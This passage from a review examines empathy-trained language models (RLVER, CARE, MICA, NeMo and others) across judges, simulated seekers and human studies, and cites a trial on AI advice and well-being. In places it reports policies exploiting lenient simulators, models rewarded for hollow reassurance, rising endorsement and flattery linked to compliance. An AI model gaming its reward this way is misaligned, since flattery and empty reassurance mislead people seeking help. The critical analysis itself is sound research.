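Most of the methods described so far did best on tests that resemble their training, as RLVER did with SAGE's characters. If a policy has become generally better at supporting people, it should keep its advantage with other judges, on other tests and when real people read its replies.

### The same models under three judges

Huang and colleagues varied both the judge and the test when they compared CARE with four earlier methods. All the models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows scores averaged over three runs, and the CARE row is for the version that uses RLVER's training procedure.

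| Training | Sentient, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Sentient, Gemini-2.5-Pro | Sentient, GPT-5.5 | EQ-Bench 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | EQ-Bench 3, Gemini-2.5-Pro | EQ-Bench 3, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| PERM | 9.6 | 9.3 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 34.9 |
| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 63.5 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
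| MICA | 79.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| CARE | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 37.7 |

RLVER scored 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark in its developers' test, but 46.5 to 65.0 in a retest. The untrained model's score also changed, from 13.3 to between 7.6 and 31.9, so comparing gains over the untrained model is fairer than comparing raw scores. RLVER gained 66 points in the original test and 33 to 46 points in the retest.

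Differences in set-up may explain part of the shortfall. DeepSeek-V3 judged the original test and had also supplied the training reward. RLVER's developers trained several versions, which scored from 61.7 to 79.2, so later results depend on which version a team tests. Prompts and conversation lengths can also affect scores. But even the smallest gain is large, so RLVER's improvement on this kind of test doesn't depend on having DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

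That improvement hardly extended to EQ-Bench 3, where RLVER scored between slightly below the untrained model and 1.7 points above it. PERM, by contrast, stayed near the untrained model on the Sentient Benchmark but gained 6.5, 3.7 and 2.8 points on EQ-Bench 3, compared with 6.5 in its developers' own test. PERM is trained on single messages, so it never learns to carry a conversation forward, which may be why SAGE's characters didn't rate it much higher than the untrained model.

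Kardia-R1 did better than the untrained model on the Sentient Benchmark and much worse on EQ-Bench 3, with all three judges. It always writes in four fixed stages, which may work poorly for role-play and transcript analysis. It also readily sides with people, which may have helped it with SAGE's characters, since some of them want someone to take their side.

These figures come from the developers of a rival method, who chose the prompts and judges and had to reproduce MICA themselves. They appear to have treated their competitors fairly. With the DeepSeek judge, PERM's gain matches the one its own developers reported, and MICA gained 8.9 points on EQ-Bench 3, compared with 1.3 in its original paper.

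CARE led MICA on the Sentient Benchmark by 12 points with the DeepSeek judge, 15 with Gemini and 14 with GPT-5.5. CARE has an advantage with the DeepSeek judge because DeepSeek models also helped to train it, but this doesn't explain its lead, which was larger with the other two judges.

### How much the judge matters

The methods rank in largely the same order under all three judges, but the size of the differences between them varies. CARE succeeded in 72% of conversations on the Sentient Benchmark with DeepSeek as the judge, 88% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5.5.

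The judges' results differ less than the success rates suggest. CARE averaged 96.5 with GPT-5.5, so most conversations must have ended just short of the 100 that normally counts as a success. RLVER averaged 65.0 with GPT-5.5, its highest average with any of the three judges, but had no successes. The untrained model's failure rate was also lower with GPT-5.5 (36%, against 88–91% with the other judges). GPT-5.5 seems to give fewer scores at either extreme, which makes success rates a poor way to compare results from different judges.

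The judge on this benchmark normally plays the seeker too, so changing the judge also changes the seeker the policy talks to. Any difference in scores could come from either change or both.

EMPA shows a more serious disagreement. The table gives scores on its overall index.

| Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| PERM | 17.2 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
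| RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| MICA | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| CARE | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

RLVER scored higher than the untrained model when DeepSeek was the judge, but slightly lower with the other two judges. MICA's gain shrank from 37 points with DeepSeek to 2.5 with GPT-5.5, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. In MICA's original experiments, changing the judge that supplied the training reward made little difference, but the judge that scored the final test stayed the same.

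CARE's gain held with every judge, although it shrank from 80 points to 15. Its higher EQ-Bench 3 scores did not come from sounding warmer, which is relevant to the complaint that models offer warmth without substance. With DeepSeek as the judge, CARE's score for depth of insight rose from 9.4 to 12.7 out of 20, while warmth rose only from 9.4 to 10.0. With GPT-5.5, insight rose from 6.4 to 8.0 and warmth fell from 9.7 to 7.8. An insight score of 8 out of 20 is still low.

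Agreement among judges can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't measure, such as the rise in endorsement that EQ-Bench 3 missed.

### Small trained models and frontier models

Huang and colleagues also applied CARE to larger and newer open models. The table shows their EQ-Bench 3 scores, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Base model | Before CARE | After CARE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.5 | 55.9 | 13.4 |
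| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | 68.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.9 | 74.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.5 | 76.4 | 2.9 |

The training added less to better base models. CARE brought the 8B model about level with the untrained 14B model, and the 14B model level with the untrained 32B model. The 32B model's gain is close in size to the variation between runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

With the same judge, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4, Gemini-2.5-Pro 82.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.3. The trained 32B model scored higher than GLM-5.2 (74.9), a far larger open model, and came close to Qwen3.7-Max (76.6). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 77.8 when judging itself. OpenAI has since released GPT-6-Astra, one of the models in the FIGS test, so the gap between the trained model and today's best models may be larger.

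PERM reports a score of 85.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model, but that score can't be compared with the ones in this ranking because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B also scored much higher on PERM's test than it did here.

Bo and colleagues compared NeMo with larger models on their own simulator, MindFlow. On characters like those it was trained on, NeMo, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 79.1, close to GPT-4o (80.6) and the chat version of GPT-5 (81.1). When the researchers changed the range of arousal curves, which determine when characters are open to guidance, NeMo fell to 73.4, while GPT-5 still scored 80.8.

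Neither method seems to have damaged the models' other abilities much. With CARE, coding scores rose on all four base models, mathematics scores barely changed on average, and instruction-following scores rose on two models and fell on two. NeMo scored close to its base model on most tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

### Do simulated seekers react as people do?

The Sentient Benchmark, EMPA and MindFlow all depend on a language model to play the seeker. SAGE's developers checked its emotion scores mainly against further ratings by the same model. Bo and colleagues had four college students rate the simulator's decisions and messages from 1 to 5 at 100 single steps in MindFlow conversations. They counted scores of 3 or higher as reasonable, and most of the decisions and messages met that threshold. These ratings don't show whether a real person would have reacted the same way.

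Bo and colleagues also replaced the language model behind MindFlow. RLVER led its base model by an average of 8.0 points with DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only 2.1 with GPT-4o-mini, where another method, PPDPP, narrowly overtook it. The ranking of methods barely changed, as they stress, but RLVER lost most of its advantage. NeMo's result in this check is hard to trust because its three scores are identical to those listed for GPT-4o in another of the paper's tables, so one set may be a copying error.

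NeMo's gains carried over to two simulators that other teams built. Its score for cognitive progress rose by 12.6 points on MindFlow, 7.3 on the simulator from PPDPP and 10.3 on the one from ES-VR, a method that rewards support for a seeker's values. RLVER gained 3.4 and 0.7 points on the two outside simulators.

A more direct check is to compare simulated users with real ones, as Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) did in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, using logs of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They cut off 4,000 conversations just before a reply from the real user and had each simulator write the next message. Some simulators were chat models told to act like a user, as in SAGE. Others were trained on about 130,000 real conversations. The table shows three of the simulators.

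| Simulator | Resemblance to real users' writing (1 = match) | Accuracy about when users criticise (F1, 0–100) | Correlation of satisfaction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions only | 0.64 | 79 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instructions only | 0.51 | 72 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on real users | 0.85 | 70 | 0.45 |

Training on real conversations made Gemma write much more like a user, but didn't make it better at predicting when a user would criticise the reply. All three simulators' satisfaction ratings agreed only moderately with the reference ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred those reference ratings from the conversations, which probably favours Gemini in the comparison. On other conversations that people had rated themselves, the trained simulators still matched people better than untrained ones of the same size.

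Users in the logs also reveal little. Gemini classed about 85% of their follow-up messages as neutral, 14% as criticism and only 1.3% as praise. SAGE's characters tend to complain and give thanks more readily. If people in distress are as reticent as these ChatGPT users, a policy that has learned from talkative characters will have much less feedback to work with. However, these logs contain all sorts of requests, and people may well say more about a bereavement than about a broken script.

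Errors in a simulator can also build up during a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on how far a policy's total reward with a simulated user can differ from its total reward with a real one:

difference ≤ R × [n × e₁ + (n − 1) × e₂ + … + 1 × eₙ].

Here n is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and e₁ to eₙ measure how differently the simulated and real users behave at each turn. An early error has the largest multiplier because it affects every later turn. For example, if the simulated woman cheers up when the model says she is bound to pass next time, but the real woman would have gone quiet, the model is then trained on later turns that would not have happened in the real conversation.

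If the error is the same size, e, at every turn, the limit is 15 × R × e for five turns and 55 × R × e for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. This is the worst case when every turn earns a reward, as in MICA. RLVER rewards only the final mood, so by the same reasoning its limit grows in proportion to the number of turns. The formula also assumes that the reward is correct. In RLVER the simulator supplies the reward too, so any mistakes in its scores add further error.

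The same paper reports that simulators given only instructions accepted wrong answers too readily, and that policies learned to exploit this. Training the simulators on human conversations led to better policies. Emotional support has no correct answers, unlike the tasks in that paper. The nearest equivalent to accepting a wrong answer is feeling better after hollow reassurance, which RLVER's standard characters sometimes did.

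### Which replies people prefer

People have compared the trained models' replies in several small studies. In PERM's user study, Wang and colleagues recruited 68 participants aged 18 to 68 and prepared 80 scenarios. For each pair of models, a participant read five cases with two replies each. For each case, the participant chose which reply showed a better understanding of the person's feelings and which dealt better with the situation.

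The paper's summary gives a 70% preference for PERM, but the detailed results vary. On messages from EmpatheticDialogues, PERM won 62.5% of comparisons with its base model, both for empathy and for dealing with the situation. Against a model trained with a general reward model, it won 50% for empathy and 61.1% for dealing with the situation. It did better on scenarios from EQ-Bench 3, winning 68.8% for empathy against the base model, and 66.7% for empathy and 72.2% for dealing with the situation against the model trained with a general reward model. The margin of error is about 10 points each way, so participants probably did prefer PERM to its base model, but by an uncertain amount.

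Wang and colleagues also report gains on a company's test of 415 everyday conversations. The company generated these conversations artificially, so the test covers another format but doesn't involve real users.

In CARE's human evaluation, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose among replies by CARE, RLVER and MICA without knowing which method produced each reply. Excluding ties, they made 435 choices, of which 51.5% went to CARE, 24.6% to RLVER and 23.9% to MICA.

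The near tie between RLVER and MICA is surprising, because MICA led RLVER by 18 to 32 points on the Sentient Benchmark. One explanation is that the annotators saw only one reply from each model, while MICA's training is meant to improve whole conversations. Another is that simulated seekers give MICA's replies higher scores for something people don't value. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether people prefer RLVER or MICA to the untrained model, which it left out. The results may favour CARE a little, because the 50 conversations come from the collection that Huang and colleagues set aside to test CARE's rubric generator.

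In NeMo's evaluation, four college students compared whole conversations that NeMo and RLVER had with the same simulated characters, again without knowing which model was which. They judged how naturally each conversation flowed, how attentive the supporter was, how deep the connection seemed and which was better overall. They preferred NeMo on most of these points, but four students are too few to draw strong conclusions about people in general.

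Bo and colleagues also tested the models on PsyDial, a collection of counselling dialogues. The models wrote replies to recorded conversations, so no client responded to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, automatic scores for overall support were 2.34 for the untrained model, 2.96 for RLVER and 3.11 for NeMo, and those for empathy were 1.81, 2.26 and 2.35. The gains therefore extended beyond simulated seekers, and human annotators again favoured NeMo over RLVER. But the scores were still modest, and RLVER, which has no separate reward for guidance, achieved most of the gain that NeMo did.

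In a separate safety test, a judge gave NeMo's replies 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for the untrained model and 4.59 for GPT-4o. NeMo's weakest area was exploring and clarifying the problem, at 3.42. Its lowest-scoring reply went to someone so distressed by constant comments about their clothes that they were afraid to go to work. The reply says this sounds difficult, suggests a few deep breaths and invites the person to go on when ready. It includes no question about who is making the comments or what has happened at work.

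These studies and the small expert comparisons of Kardia-R1 and the counselling models suggest that people often prefer the trained models' replies. But in all of them, the people choosing were reading someone else's conversation. Such readers often overlook endorsement, and they can't report whether the reply helped.

### From preference to benefit

A person can prefer a reply, follow its advice and still feel no better a few weeks later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK population.

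Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers also varied whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether it gave concrete advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, whose conversations also produced suggestions. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial for a figure of up to 79%. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

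Well-being did not show a matching improvement. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference between the two groups was −0.02, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage from discussing a problem was probably very small. People had slightly better well-being when the model was given personal information than when it was not, but they did no better than the control group.

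People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't. The same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who follow advice may be more motivated or more inclined to report good news, so this difference isn't evidence that the personal advice worked.

The researchers found no sign of harm on average. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse, at similar rates in every group. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, though it would have affected fewer than 1% of participants.

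The trial is limited evidence about emotional support. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It involved one short session with people who mostly had everyday problems, and GPT-4o had not received any of the empathy training described here. A model that asked better questions might do more good. But the trial does show that acting on a model's advice and benefiting from it are different outcomes, neither of which a preference study measures.

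It also tentatively warns against rewards that favour agreement. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the model had flattered them more. The researchers did not vary the flattery themselves, so it may not have been the cause. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

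Greater perceived empathy could also lead people to use a model more, whether or not it helps them. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 users in seven countries and found that they experienced a model's empathy and its likeness to a human as a single quality. People who rated this quality highly tended to trust the model more. The link between trust and use was important for more educated and wealthier users, while older and poorer users relied more on practical benefits such as constant availability. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show that empathy caused the trust. Frequent use also isn't necessarily dependence.

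Some empathy rewards, such as SAGE's emotion score and PERM's reception score, directly encourage this kind of involvement. For the woman who failed her driving test, a short conversation followed by a call to her employer about the March date might be a better result. Measuring that would mean following the same people over weeks of use and asking whether they turned to the model more and to friends less, and whether their problems got smaller.
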